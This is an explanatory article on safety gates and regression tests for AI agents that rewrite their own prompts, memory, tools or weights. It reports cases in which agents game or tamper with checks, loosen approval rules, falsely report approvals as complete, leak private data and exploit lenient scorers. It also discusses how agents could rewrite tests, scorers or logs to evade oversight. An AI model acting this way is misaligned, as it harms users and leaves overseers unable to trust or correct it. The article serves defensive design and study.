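# Safety test suites that self-modifying AI agents must pass before an update is adopted

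## Agents that rewrite themselves, and the step that accepts a rewrite

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it read files, run code, send messages or change records in a company's systems. Some agents also change themselves by rewriting their instructions, storing notes and tools for later use or, more rarely, retraining the underlying model. The changed version then takes over the work. A safety regression suite is a set of checks for harmful behaviour that earlier versions of the agent passed and that every changed version must pass again. When the suite is used as a gate, a change goes live only if the changed version passes. The practice comes from software engineering, where developers have long re-run old tests after each change. Most of the research on applying it to self-modifying agents dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it consists of preprints whose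 authors test their own system on a modest number of tasks.

### What an agent can edit

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training. The harness is everything around the model that shapes what it does: prompts, notes, memory, tools, the control code that decides when to retry or stop, and skills, which are stored procedures that the agent loads when a task needs them. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven jobs that a harness does at run time. Some are clerical, such as shortening a long history so that it still fits into the model's input. Others are protective, such as confining the agent's code to a sandbox, enforcing permissions and requiring human approval at certain steps. The harness, which a self-improving agent edits, therefore contains some of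 the agent's safeguards.

A self-edit is a change to the harness or the weights that the agent proposes, or that an optimizer proposes on its behalf. The simplest self-edits change text, such as adding a line to a prompt or a note about what went wrong last time. These edits work only through the model, which may follow the text closely, loosely or not at all. Edits to tools and control code change what the agent is able to do, regardless of how the model interprets its instructions. Wei and colleagues draw the same distinction, between "interpreted" state and executable revisions, and note that it depends on the role of the edited file, not on whether the file contains code.

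Retraining the weights is the hardest kind of change to inspect. A reviewer can read a changed prompt or compare two versions of a script line by line, but finding out why two sets of weights behave differently can take controlled experiments. Edits to the harness, such as its prompts and scripts, are also cheaper and work on commercial models whose weights the user never sees. Most of the systems below therefore do not change the weights.

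A self-edit differs from an ordinary bad answer because it lasts. Wei and colleagues count a system as self-evolving only if later runs load the accepted change and the updating mechanism stays in place to make further changes. If an agent saves wrong advice as a standing rule, it will repeat that advice to customers until somebody finds the rule. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, add that a stored preference or workaround that was safe where it arose can become unsafe once the agent reuses it with wider scope or more authority.

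### One cycle, on an invented example

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that looks up accounts, answers questions about orders and changes contact details on request. Its prompt contains the rule: "Before you change an email address, send a code to the phone number on file and ask the customer to read it back." The shop keeps 100 test tasks, each with a simulated customer and a script that checks whether the request went through. The current assistant, called the incumbent, completes 71 of them.

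The proposer, the component that suggests self-edits, now looks for improvements. It is usually a language model, sometimes the same one that does the work. It goes through the records of the 29 failures and finds a group of customers who had changed their phone, never received the code, and got no further. It adds a line to the prompt: "If the customer cannot receive the code, confirm their name and postcode instead." The edited agent, called the candidate, has the same model and tools as before and differs only by that sentence. On the same 100 tasks, the candidate completes 80. The gate is the rule that accepts or rejects a candidate after this comparison. If the rule is "adopt whichever scores higher", the candidate replaces the incumbent and the next round of edits starts from it.

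Anyone who has seen a parcel addressed to the customer knows the name and postcode. None of the 100 tasks includes an impostor, so the new line could not lower the candidate's score. Suppose the shop also keeps 20 tasks in which a stranger tries to change the email address on someone else's account. The incumbent changes the address in none of them, and the candidate does so in 14. The harm rate, the share of test runs in which the agent takes the harmful action being tested for, has risen from 0 to 70%. A gate that includes these tasks rejects the candidate and keeps the incumbent. The proposer tries again, perhaps with a line that refers customers without a working phone to a human employee. That version completes 76 of the ordinary tasks and makes none of the changes the impostors request, so the shop adopts it.

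The code sent to the phone is a safeguard, meaning a single rule in the harness that prevents a harm. The rejected edit did not change the rule's wording but created a way to bypass it, which is one reason reading the changed lines cannot replace running the agent.

The example contains two gates. The capability gate tests whether the candidate does the job better than the incumbent, and the safety gate tests whether it still behaves safely. The safety gate has to be a separate condition that no gain in helpfulness can offset. Pooling all the tasks and comparing totals would save effort, but an unsafe candidate could then win. With five impostor tasks added to the hundred ordinary ones, the incumbent would score 76 of 105, while the postcode version would score 80 even if it handed over the account all five times.

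Chen and colleagues make the same separation in their formal description of a self-evolving agent. Each candidate carries a usefulness score and, separately, the evidence on safety and authorization that must exist before anyone commits the change. They state the principle as "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion". They say usefulness and safety need not conflict, but they cite experiments in which experience from harmless tasks made agents less safe. They also note that a safety pass covers only the controls written down by then.

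Published gates mostly test capability. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, give a general formula for harness improvement that maximizes the expected share of solved tasks while keeping token use under a limit. The formula accepts a candidate only if its modified code actually runs and it does no worse than the starting harness on held-out tasks. This gate would test how a candidate handles impostors only if the tasks included them. The existing systems they compare use similar criteria. HarnessBank keeps a patch when a trace confirms that the new code executes and brings a net gain. SoL-Pi keeps edits that improve the trade-off between tasks solved and tokens used.

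### From proofs to benchmark scores

The best-known early design had a far stricter gate. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. The program starts with a problem solver, which can be quite poor, and a proof searcher. It also carries a set of axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards from the present until the end of the machine's life:

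u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

The proof searcher works through pairs, each consisting of a program that would rewrite the machine and a proof about that program. It stops when a proof shows that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine executes the rewrite only after finding such a proof, and may replace all of its code, including the proof searcher.

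Schmidhuber's Gödel machine compares each proposed rewrite with keeping its current code and continuing to search, so the comparison accounts for any better rewrite it would find later. Schmidhuber derives from this that each accepted change is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources. But the machine has to pass over every improvement it cannot prove. Some are unprovable because, as Gödel showed in 1931, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Many more are out of reach because the proof would take too long. The proof also concerns utility rather than safety as such, so it accounts for a harm only if the utility function does.

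Nobody has a usable set of axioms for agents built on language models. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that runs tests. One would expect it to help a coding agent, but a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. The paper replaces the requirement for a proof with evidence from benchmarks.

The system begins with one coding agent, built around a frozen model, that has two tools: a command line and a file editor. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring high scorers with few offspring. The parent analyses its own benchmark logs, proposes a feature, and adds it to its own code. The new agent then takes a coding benchmark in stages, because the scores are noisy and the runs are expensive. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, every agent gets 10 tasks, and those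 that can still edit code get 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the archive's top two goes on to 200. After 80 iterations and about two weeks of computing, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The test for entering the archive is very permissive: an agent only has to compile and still be able to edit code. A worse score does not exclude it, and two of the final winner's ancestors scored below their parents. This makes sense for a search in a sandbox, since a weak version can lead to a better one. Wei and colleagues distinguish archiving a version, which keeps it for further search, from adopting it, which means that later work runs on it.

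Zhang and colleagues isolated all runs, limited their time and kept a traceable record of every change. They report no malicious behaviour, although one agent tampered with a check in a side experiment. They warn that if the benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, the self-modification loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower and less expensive method, which improves prompts and keeps the model's weights frozen. A language model reads the records of a few runs, along with scores and written feedback such as compiler errors, then identifies the instruction at fault and rewrites it. The new prompt is tested on the same small batch of tasks. If its average score beats its parent's, it joins a pool of candidates and is scored on a larger validation set. GEPA chooses the next parent from prompts that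 are best on at least one validation task, after discarding those that another prompt dominates, so prompts that do well on only some tasks can stay in use. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation average. Across six tasks, it beat a standard reinforcement-learning method, which adjusts weights, by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer runs. It matters for safety that the first check covers only a handful of tasks and that GEPA selects prompts by score alone.

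Self-Harness comes closest to what an engineer would call a gate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, have the same fixed model do the tasks and propose changes to its own harness. The system groups failures by cause, the model writes several small edits, each aimed at one cause, and every edit becomes a candidate. The tasks come in two sets. The model sees records from the held-in set and never sees the held-out set. If Δin and Δho are the changes in the number of tasks passed on each, the system accepts a candidate only when

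Δin ≥ 0, Δho ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0.

A candidate edit that gains ten tasks on one set but loses one on the other is rejected. Rejected edits stay on record, and accepted edits from the same round go into the next harness together. In tests of three models on three benchmarks, the final harness did better than the initial one on both sets in all nine combinations. GLM-5's pass rate on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across several apps, rose from 44.4% to 85.0% without any change to its weights.

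### Regression testing when the program writes its own next version

Software engineers call it a regression when a change breaks something elsewhere that used to work. To catch regressions, they keep their old tests. Each time they fix a bug, they add a test that would have caught it, and they rerun the whole collection before accepting any change. A newly failing test blocks the change until someone explains the failure. This works well largely because a conventional program nearly always does the same thing when given the same input.

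The same version of an agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time, because the model picks its words partly at random. If a candidate hands over the account to one impostor in ten, a single run of the test will clear it nine times out of ten. The gate therefore has to compare two estimated pass rates, either of which may be off. Self-Harness runs each candidate twice and adds up the passes. *RRSI* (2026), another method for evolving harnesses, accepts edits only against a baseline adjusted for noise.

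Noise can make a change look like an improvement. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) develops a statistical substitute for Schmidhuber's proof and tests it on the training of image classifiers, not on agents. On one dataset, a changed setting looked 2.9 percentage points better after four training runs. With twelve longer runs, every such gain disappeared, and one candidate ended about four points behind the existing setting. Some of the gains in Self-Harness rest on similarly weak evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5's held-out pass rate rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one more success in 66 attempts (33 tasks tried twice each).

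The Self-Harness rule also differs from ordinary regression testing in that it compares totals rather than individual test results. A candidate that breaks one held-out task and fixes another has Δho = 0 and passes, whereas a software team would stop at the newly failing test. That trade may be acceptable for coding tasks. If the same rule were applied to safety checks, however, it could accept an update that stops an agent from leaking addresses and makes it start issuing refunds to strangers.

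A programmer who makes a test pass usually has some idea of what the test is for, whereas a self-modifying agent's proposer generates many edits from the test failures, and the loop keeps those that score well. Some of these edits will fit the tests and little else. Holding tasks back from the proposer helps, but Wei and colleagues object that Self-Harness uses the same held-out set every round, so its results determine which edits survive and thereby influence later versions. They also require that the final scorer and its records be outside anything a candidate can modify. Software teams seldom have to state this requirement because their programs do not rewrite the test suite.

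Zhang and colleagues studied small edits under fixed benchmarks. They think higher-stakes changes to a harness would need a stronger acceptance rule than their own, which requires that the pass rate not fall.

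## How self-edits damage safety

A stronger acceptance rule has to fit the damage that self-edits do, which shows most clearly in agents that changed themselves without a safety gate. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied four ways such agents change: retraining the model, accumulating memory, creating tools, and rearranging the workflow, meaning the order of model calls that leads to an answer. For all but tool creation, they ran the same safety tests before and after the agent improved itself. In most of their experiments, nobody tried to corrupt the agent while it evolved. Their models date from 2024 and 2025, and studies from 2026 add newer models and longer sequences of tasks.

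### Retraining that erodes refusals

Absolute-Zero is a training method in which one model writes coding puzzles, solves them, and learns from whether its answers are correct, which is checked by running the code. It uses no outside data, and the puzzles contain nothing openly harmful. Shao and colleagues compared four models trained this way with the Qwen2.5 models they started from, which have 7 or 14 billion parameters. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points for all four models. The drop was far larger on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests to write malicious code. Refusals fell from 50 to 1 for the smaller coding model and from 52 to 8 for the larger one.

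The researchers also repeated the training of the two smaller models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety drifted down during training. A gate that compares each version only with its predecessor could therefore approve a long series of small losses.

However, these models gave unsafe answers to roughly a third of the HarmBench requests even before the self-training, so the experiment does not show how much safety a thoroughly safety-trained model would lose. A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, also scored lower on a test of agent safety after training on planning tasks that language models had generated.

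A third method, SEAgent, trains a model to operate a computer by setting it increasingly difficult tasks based on its recent failures. After this training, the agent completed the unsafe action in 55.3% of 140 risky situations, up from 39.5%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for tasks involving captchas. Each category held only about 14 cases on average, so the figures for individual categories are uncertain. The initial agent also refused some harmful instructions and avoided clicking on phishing sites, while the retrained agent carried out those instructions and no longer avoided the sites.

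Repairing a model's safety after self-modification worked only partly. Shao and colleagues gave one of the Absolute-Zero models a short course of safety training, which raised its share of safe answers on HarmBench from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original 64.0%.

### Stored experience and rearranged steps

An agent can start refusing fewer harmful requests without any change to its weights. SE-Agent, a coding agent, writes down strategies from past work and reads them before the next task. Shao and colleagues ran it on 50 software bugs in three rounds, using Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter model. They then gave the model the accumulated notes along with the 160 malware requests. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This result is more worrying than the one for Absolute-Zero because the model started out refusing nearly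 everything.

The prompt for the later test contained the notes and also told the model to learn from its earlier successes, while the prompt for the first test only called it a helpful coding assistant. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the notes from the effect of that instruction. Still, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern in simulated household and web tasks, with memory drawn entirely from harmless tasks. Tests after every 20 steps showed that attacks succeeded more often soon after the agents began storing experience, and no model returned to its initial level of safety.

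Memory can also teach an agent a bad shortcut. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent records of three successful and three unsuccessful past interactions, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the records favoured calming the patient, and Gemini-2.5-Pro reassured a gunshot victim and suggested deep breathing. Across seven models, the average rate of unsafe responses was 71.8%, compared with zero without the records. The researchers wrote the records to make the shortcut attractive, so the figure measures how often models follow misleading memories, not how often agents form them.

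In one simulation, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B handled customer service for 100 rounds and stored the rating it received for each reply. Its behaviour on ten test questions stayed stable until round 60, then abruptly worsened. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to please customers. This is a single run, and simulated customers can rate replies oddly. For example, one evaluator prompt in the paper's appendix calls for a high score only if the salesperson lies about the product. But the episode matters for gate design because no one edited a prompt or a line of code, so a gate that doesn't check memory entries would have had nothing to test.

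Changes to the workflow can do similar damage. AFlow, which searches for better arrangements of model calls, ran 20 rounds of optimization on programming exercises and replaced a single call to Qwen2.5-72B with three independent attempts and a step that selects one of the answers. Nothing in this arrangement looks dangerous, but the refusal rate on the malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selecting step tended to choose the most detailed answer. In one case, it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over a version that only printed a message. An instruction to consider safety when selecting lowered the rate of successful attacks only to 77.5%.

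### Unsafe tools and skills kept for reuse

Shao and colleagues tested tool creation by giving agents pairs of tasks. In the first, they invited the agent to write and keep a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive into a folder. The second called for the same operation in a situation where a careless tool does harm, such as unpacking an archive with a file path crafted to overwrite a system file. Across 25 pairs and eight models, the agents acted unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In some cases the stored tool was flawed, while in others the agent left out a check when using a sound tool.

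A tool that is adequate for one task can also be unsafe when an agent reuses it for another. One agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which could reveal who the patients were.

The 65.5% figure has no baseline. An agent that wrote fresh code for the second task might have made many of the same mistakes, so the experiment shows that agents keep unsafe tools but not how much keeping them adds to the risk. In a separate test that simulated an attack, the researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. Six models refused between 0.27% and 7.28% of the 371 samples. An explicit instruction to assess safety before building the tool raised the best model's refusal rate, but only to 69.0%, so an agent's own judgement is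 a poor substitute for an outside check on the code it imports.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows skills from the task that produced them to later tasks that used them. In its example, a user asks a coding agent to add a script that sends local configuration files, which often contain passwords, to a team server, and to save this as the standard procedure. The agent stores it as a skill. Many tasks later, in another session, the agent is asked only for the standard scripts, and it sends the files out again. Without the skill, the same request is safe.

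Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-learning method on 25 sequences of 21 tasks. In each sequence, blocks of three malicious tasks alternate with blocks of three harmless ones, and the agent may revise its skills after each block. The last three tasks, all harmless, run in a new session that keeps only the skills. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 did harm there. The highest harm rate was 30.7%. Compared with agents that kept no skills, 15 combinations completed more of the harmless learning tasks, and 17 did more harm on the malicious ones. A test suite that measured only capability would have approved many of these skills.

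Half of the learning tasks came from an attacker, though, and replacing them with harmless ones cut the mean harm rate in the new session from 13.1% to 1.5%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about agents that take instructions from strangers than about agents that drift by themselves. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, since the colleague who asks for the configuration script may mean well. All the agents also ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, and a more cautious model might decline to save such procedures.

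Adding harmless experience to the same update left the unsafe step in place alongside the useful ones. One method, running on the OpenClaw agent, wrote very general unsafe skills that no task in the new session retrieved. A gate that only ran those tasks would have missed these skills, but reading the stored files would have revealed them.

### Rules loosened, overruled or removed

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) takes the closest look at what agents write into their own instructions. Its agents act as personal assistants to a fictional woman, Alice, whose emails, calendar, bank records and medical appointments fill 89 files. Each of 48 task sequences starts with ordinary requests that invite the agent to become more efficient or thorough. The agent may edit one part of its harness, which can be its instruction files, its memory, or its tools and skills. The researchers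 then switch off editing and give the agent tasks where any new habits may be out of place, such as writing to a friend instead of an insurer. For comparison, a paired agent that never edits itself gets the same tasks. The study tested three recent models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

On the final tests, the evolved agents behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 cases (43.9%) and the unchanged agents in none. The unchanged agents had no failures because Das and colleagues built the tests with an automated search, which rewrote each request up to five times to find a version on which the evolved agent failed and the unchanged one did not. The results for every version the search tried are more informative: the evolved agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged agents in 833 (24%). On 242 of the versions, only the unchanged agent failed. Even this gap between 32% and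 24% probably overstates the effect on ordinary work, since the search was designed to find failures of the evolved agent.

Among the self-edits that Das and colleagues reproduce, one by a Kimi K2.5 agent loosened a rule in its original instructions that required it to seek the user's approval for certain steps. The agent added an entry to its instruction file under which "Approval needed" leads to "Assume standard delegation thresholds". Later, in a message about a supplier whose record was still pending, it said that the internal approvals were complete. A GPT 5.6 Luna agent made a similar change in code by writing a skill that hides booking references only when the caller asks for it. The resulting harm was mild because the agent showed the references in an internal summary but left them out of the version meant for others.

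Other edits leave the old rule in place and add a new one that competes with it. After some work on insurance forms, a Grok 4.3 agent wrote itself a rule to "ALWAYS include the subscriber's complete member ID, group number, employer" in such tasks. It was later asked to tell a friend that Alice might be late for dinner, and to give full details, including banking details. It sent him her bank account number, balance and insurance details, whereas the unedited agent handled the same request safely. Das and colleagues report that failures from edited instruction files often took this form, with an "always" or "default" rule overriding the safety text at the top of the file.

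None of the reproduced edits deletes a rule outright. The closest case in the literature so far is the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that tampered with a check in a side experiment. Deletion is still worth guarding against, because a proposer that rewrites a whole prompt can accidentally drop a line, and no capability test would detect the loss.

Of the three parts of the harness, edits to tools and skills led to the highest failure rate in the final tests, 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for instruction files and 37.1% for memory. The resulting failures were also harder to detect from the agent's reasoning. A monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning before each response caught about nine in ten harmful outputs after edits to instructions or memory, but 54.8% after edits to tools and skills. An agent can reason harmlessly and then call a tool that contains the flaw.

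### Suggested causes

Shao and colleagues offer three hypotheses. Safety training may be shallow because developers usually add it late, so further changes easily wear it away. Agents may trust their own past experience and outside material too readily. Repeated feedback on task success may strengthen a tendency to pursue the goal and please the user at the expense of everything else.

The second explanation has some experimental support. When the researchers told the SE-Agent model to treat its memories as references and decide independently, successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the 0.6% at the start. The design of SEABench fits the third explanation, because the agents received feedback on whether they completed the task but never on whether they behaved safely. Chen and colleagues describe a related mechanism, which they too call only a possible one. In it, the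 agent treats an observation as evidence, then as an instruction, and finally as permission to use a tool. Each step looks like an improvement if the process for selecting updates ignores cases where the lesson does not hold.

None of the studies covered here isolates the edit responsible for a failure. Das and colleagues say that doing so would require a control agent that differs from the evolved one only in that edit, and they leave this to future work.

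### Matching the damage to checks

In a deployment checklist, Shao and colleagues recommend running a safety-critical test suite on every self-modified component before it goes live. Such a suite would have to examine different things for different forms of damage.

| Form of damage | Evidence | Limits of the evidence | Check that could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule deleted | No measured case in these studies | Expected more than observed | Compare the list of rules before and after the edit, since a behavioural test can miss the loss if a second safeguard still blocks the harm |
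| A rule reworded more loosely | Das and colleagues: an approval step became an assumption, and hiding booking references became optional | A handful of reproduced edits, from tests selected for failure | Tasks in which the rule must take effect, including some where the user presses for speed or completeness |
| A new instruction, note or step that competes with a rule | Das and colleagues: "always" rules prevailed over safety text. Shao and colleagues: refusals fell after memory and workflow changes | Memory test changed the prompt as well, and the workflow result comes from one older model | Run the complete edited agent on harmful requests and in settings unlike the one where the edit arose |
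| An unsafe skill or tool kept for reuse | Mao and colleagues: 15 of 21 combinations did harm in a new session. Shao and colleagues: 65.5% unsafe reuse of tools | Half of the learning tasks written by an attacker and a single model in the first, no baseline and older models in the second | Inspect the stored text and code, then use it in a new session with hostile inputs |
| Refusals lost through weight training | Shao and colleagues: malware refusals fell from 50 to 1 and from 52 to 8 out of 160 | Small models from 2024 that were not very safe to begin with | A fixed set of harmful requests, with results compared to the original model as well as the incumbent |

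## Deciding what the agent may not edit

A check detects damage only if the agent cannot rewrite the check. Suppose the online shop keeps its 20 impostor tasks in the same folder as the assistant's prompt, and the proposer may edit anything in that folder. The assistant has just failed 14 of the tasks because of the postcode rule. The proposer can remove the rule, or it can make every task pass by changing the test script to count a caller who knows the right name and postcode as the account holder. It can do this without intending to deceive, since programmers also sometimes conclude that a test is wrong.

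Three other edits have the same effect. The agent could alter the scorer, the program that turns the record of a run into a pass or a fail. It could alter the acceptance rule, for instance by raising the number of harms the gate allows. Or it could alter the logs the scorer reads, for instance by adding a phone code that nobody sent. The choice of individual tests therefore matters little until the tests, the scorer, the acceptance rule and the logs are all out of the agent's reach.

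### Why the agent should not judge its own edits

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, kept an agent and its tools the same and varied only the judge that decided whether to keep each change. A simulation of users, running in a container that the agent could not reach, measured each change's actual effect. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured effect was zero or negative. When the agent's own verdict decided, the loop kept every change, and later regressions erased 19% of the best result it had reached.

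A stricter judge, which read the full text of the work, the changes and its own past verdicts, did not solve the problem. 44% of the changes it accepted were regressions, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a task where success was visible in the text itself, the same judge no longer mistook stagnation for progress. This suggests that the shop's scorer should check the database to see whether the email address changed and ignore the assistant's account of the conversation. The study is a small pilot that measured usefulness, not harm, so it supports the design of the scorer more than any particular error rate.

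Even an honest agent needs an outside check on its updates. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets agents write themselves a new rule after a failure, then replays up to three sessions with that failure and up to two that had gone well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one failed session, and no score in any replayed session may fall by 0.05 or more. Replay led to 383 rejections. In 211 of them, the rule had helped with the original failure but worsened something that used to work, so an agent that kept every rule that helped with its latest failure would have kept all 211.

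Some of those 211 may be noise, because each test covers at most five sessions. The scores also measure task performance rather than safety. The agent's tools cannot reach the evaluator, the gate, the replayed sessions or the record of accepted rules, but Tayebati and colleagues assume the agent does not look for a way around this restriction.

### Ways to draw the boundary, and what they cost

The simplest boundary is a list of protected files. *Safety & Anti-Crash Guarantees*, a document for the coding agent yoyo, which rewrites its own source code in public, says that only human maintainers may change the files that define the agent's identity and personality, the script that runs the evolution loop, the script that cleans incoming requests, the website builder, and the configuration of the automatic checks. The stated reason is that the agent might weaken its own safety checks while trying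 to "improve" them.

In addition to this list, yoyo uses ordinary software checks. Each change must compile and pass the tests before the agent saves it, and a second set of checks runs after the agent uploads the code. If the build is broken at the end of a session, the agent gets up to three attempts to repair it. If all three fail, the script restores the source files from before the session.

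The tests are not on the protected list. Written rules in the agent's skills forbid deleting them and call for a new test before each new feature. Locking every test file would stop the agent from adding tests for new features. But the agent can still loosen what a test expects without deleting it, and a written rule works only if the model follows it. A project with safety tests could keep them in a protected folder and let the agent write its feature tests elsewhere.

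A program can enforce the list without relying on the model. Evolver's *protected files*, documentation for another self-modification tool, shows code that compares every changed file with the protected paths before the tool finalizes an edit. The list includes the agent's memory, passwords and configuration, mainly to prevent crashes and data loss. An optional setting lets the tool repair its own code. Without such an exception, a person has to fix any fault in a protected file. If yoyo's loop script broke, for example, its maintainers would have to repair it by hand.

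Running the tests and the scorer in a separate process also protects against edits that the list missed. *LoopSkill* (2026) describes a strict version for an experiment with coding agents. Once the agent could no longer write anything, a neutral process saved the agent's changes as a fixed file. A scorer without network access then applied them to a clean copy of the project, restored the official tests, added private ones and ran everything once. Any test the agent had altered in its own copy therefore had no effect on the score. A valid result was final, and an equipment failure counted as no result.

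*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) applies the same separation over many generations. Its agents write mathematical proofs and may edit their whole workspace, but a fixed program outside it handles proof checking, scoring and benchmark management. Running a separate process takes computing time and engineering work, and faults in that process can go unnoticed for a while. Using a separate model to judge safety also helps. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that if one learned model both proposes actions and judges their safety, the same prediction error can affect both decisions.

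Hidden test cases protect against an agent that never edits the tests but learns to pass those particular ones. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) combines hidden tests with protection against editing. The agent's instructions forbid skipping tests or loosening thresholds, and the final scores come from tasks stored outside its workspace, which it cannot edit even if it ignores the instructions.

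*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to hide the gate's workings. If a candidate's behavior can depend on what the gate will decide about it, then a candidate can exist that behaves well if rejected and badly if accepted. The gate must then either discard an improvement or let in a harmful version. The proof uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which allows a program to refer to its own code, and it covers any gate that must always give an answer. It shows that such candidates exist, but not that a language model would find one. Designers have to choose which of the two errors to risk, and for a safety gate they should prefer missing improvements.

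Hiding tests deprives the proposer of information it could use to improve. Park and Choi found that this did little harm in their setting. When the agent learned whether the gate had accepted its change but not the scores, the average result was 110.0, compared with 113.0. The agent can still learn something about the hidden cases from accept and reject decisions, and this matters more as the number of edits grows.

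Some projects freeze individual lines of text instead of whole files. The rules of evoclaw, a skill for agents that revise their own standing instructions, mark each line of those instructions as core or mutable. The agent may never add, change or delete a core line, must send other changes through a proposal process, and has to alert a person if it notices an altered core line. Because these rules are themselves only text, a program should check the core lines for changes after every edit. That check would still miss the Grok agent's "always include" rule described by Das and colleagues, which left the original safety text intact and overrode it. A frozen rule that becomes outdated also stays in place until a person replaces it.

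Human approval can cover edits that automatic checks handle poorly, but people who receive too many requests stop reading them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls this "approval fatigue" and proposes sorting an agent's actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Some are always blocked, low-risk ones go through, and a person decides the rest. The same sorting can work for edits. A change to the tone of order summaries can go through the automatic gate, while a change to permissions, frozen safety text or a tool that sends data outside the company should wait for a person's approval.

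Requiring human approval also affects how a system is classified. *Who Improves the Robot?* places workflows in which people choose which updates to keep at the lowest of its six levels of self-improvement. This is a drawback for researchers who want to demonstrate autonomy, but it need not matter to an operator.

### The Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) combines most of these measures in a system that searches for better answers to research problems, such as smaller quantum circuits. Agents propose solutions, and a separate meta agent proposes edits to the harness. The editable part, which Ganesan calls the genome, holds the prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of lessons and the meta agent's own procedure. The kernel, which no agent may edit, holds the scorers, the hidden test data, the gate, the version history and the budget. Anything the agent might have a legitimate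 reason to change belongs in the genome, unless changing it would let the agent alter its own grade.

The agents work in sandboxes that contain no kernel code, hidden data or passwords. The kernel records their tool calls itself and scores each solution in a separate sandbox. When the meta agent proposes a self-edit, the kernel first checks which files changed. It rejects the edit without grading it if the edit touches a kernel folder, changes even one byte of a kernel file, or covers more than 12 files. Otherwise, it compares the candidate with the incumbent on three tasks the meta agent can learn from and two it cannot. The score on each set may fall by at most 0.03, and the candidate may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run. All five tasks are programming exercises, so the gate is strongly protected but tests capability rather than safety.

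A candidate that scores more than 0.3 above the incumbent goes to a person for review instead of into use, because such a jump may well mean that it has found a flaw in the test. The threshold works only if scores have room to rise that much. The incumbent already scored 0.927 and 1.000 on the two sets of tasks, so if 1 is the highest possible score, no candidate could have triggered the review.

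The gate graded only one self-edit, which consisted of four lessons the system had drawn from its first 16 runs. The candidate scored 0.944 against the incumbent's 0.927 on the first set and matched it on the second, but the kernel rejected it because it cost 2.02 times as much. Every research result in the paper came from the original genome. A single rejection based on cost is weak evidence of how well the gate would stop a harmful edit.

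Agents exploited lenient scoring four times while searching for solutions, usually within one iteration. One task was to build the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. An agent wrote four of the network's five parameters as constants in the code and reported a network with one parameter. In a search for planets, agents claimed that a star's light dipped by 500 to 1,200%, which is impossible because a dip cannot exceed 100%.

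Ganesan tightened the rules for the planet search and scored the same list of claims again. The score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 on the public data and from 77.5 to 21.75 on the hidden data. Hiding the data had not helped enough because the scoring rules were too generous. Ganesan acknowledges that the private test sets were only as good as the programs that scored them, and that two of them were exploitable for a full iteration. Ganesan still credits private data, together with testing the scorers on known good and bad cases, as the defence that worked. In two of the four incidents, the agent had described the exploit in its own notes or final message, so reading these was an easy way to catch it. Ganesan saw no attempt to read the hidden data or escape the sandbox, but did not search the records systematically for one.

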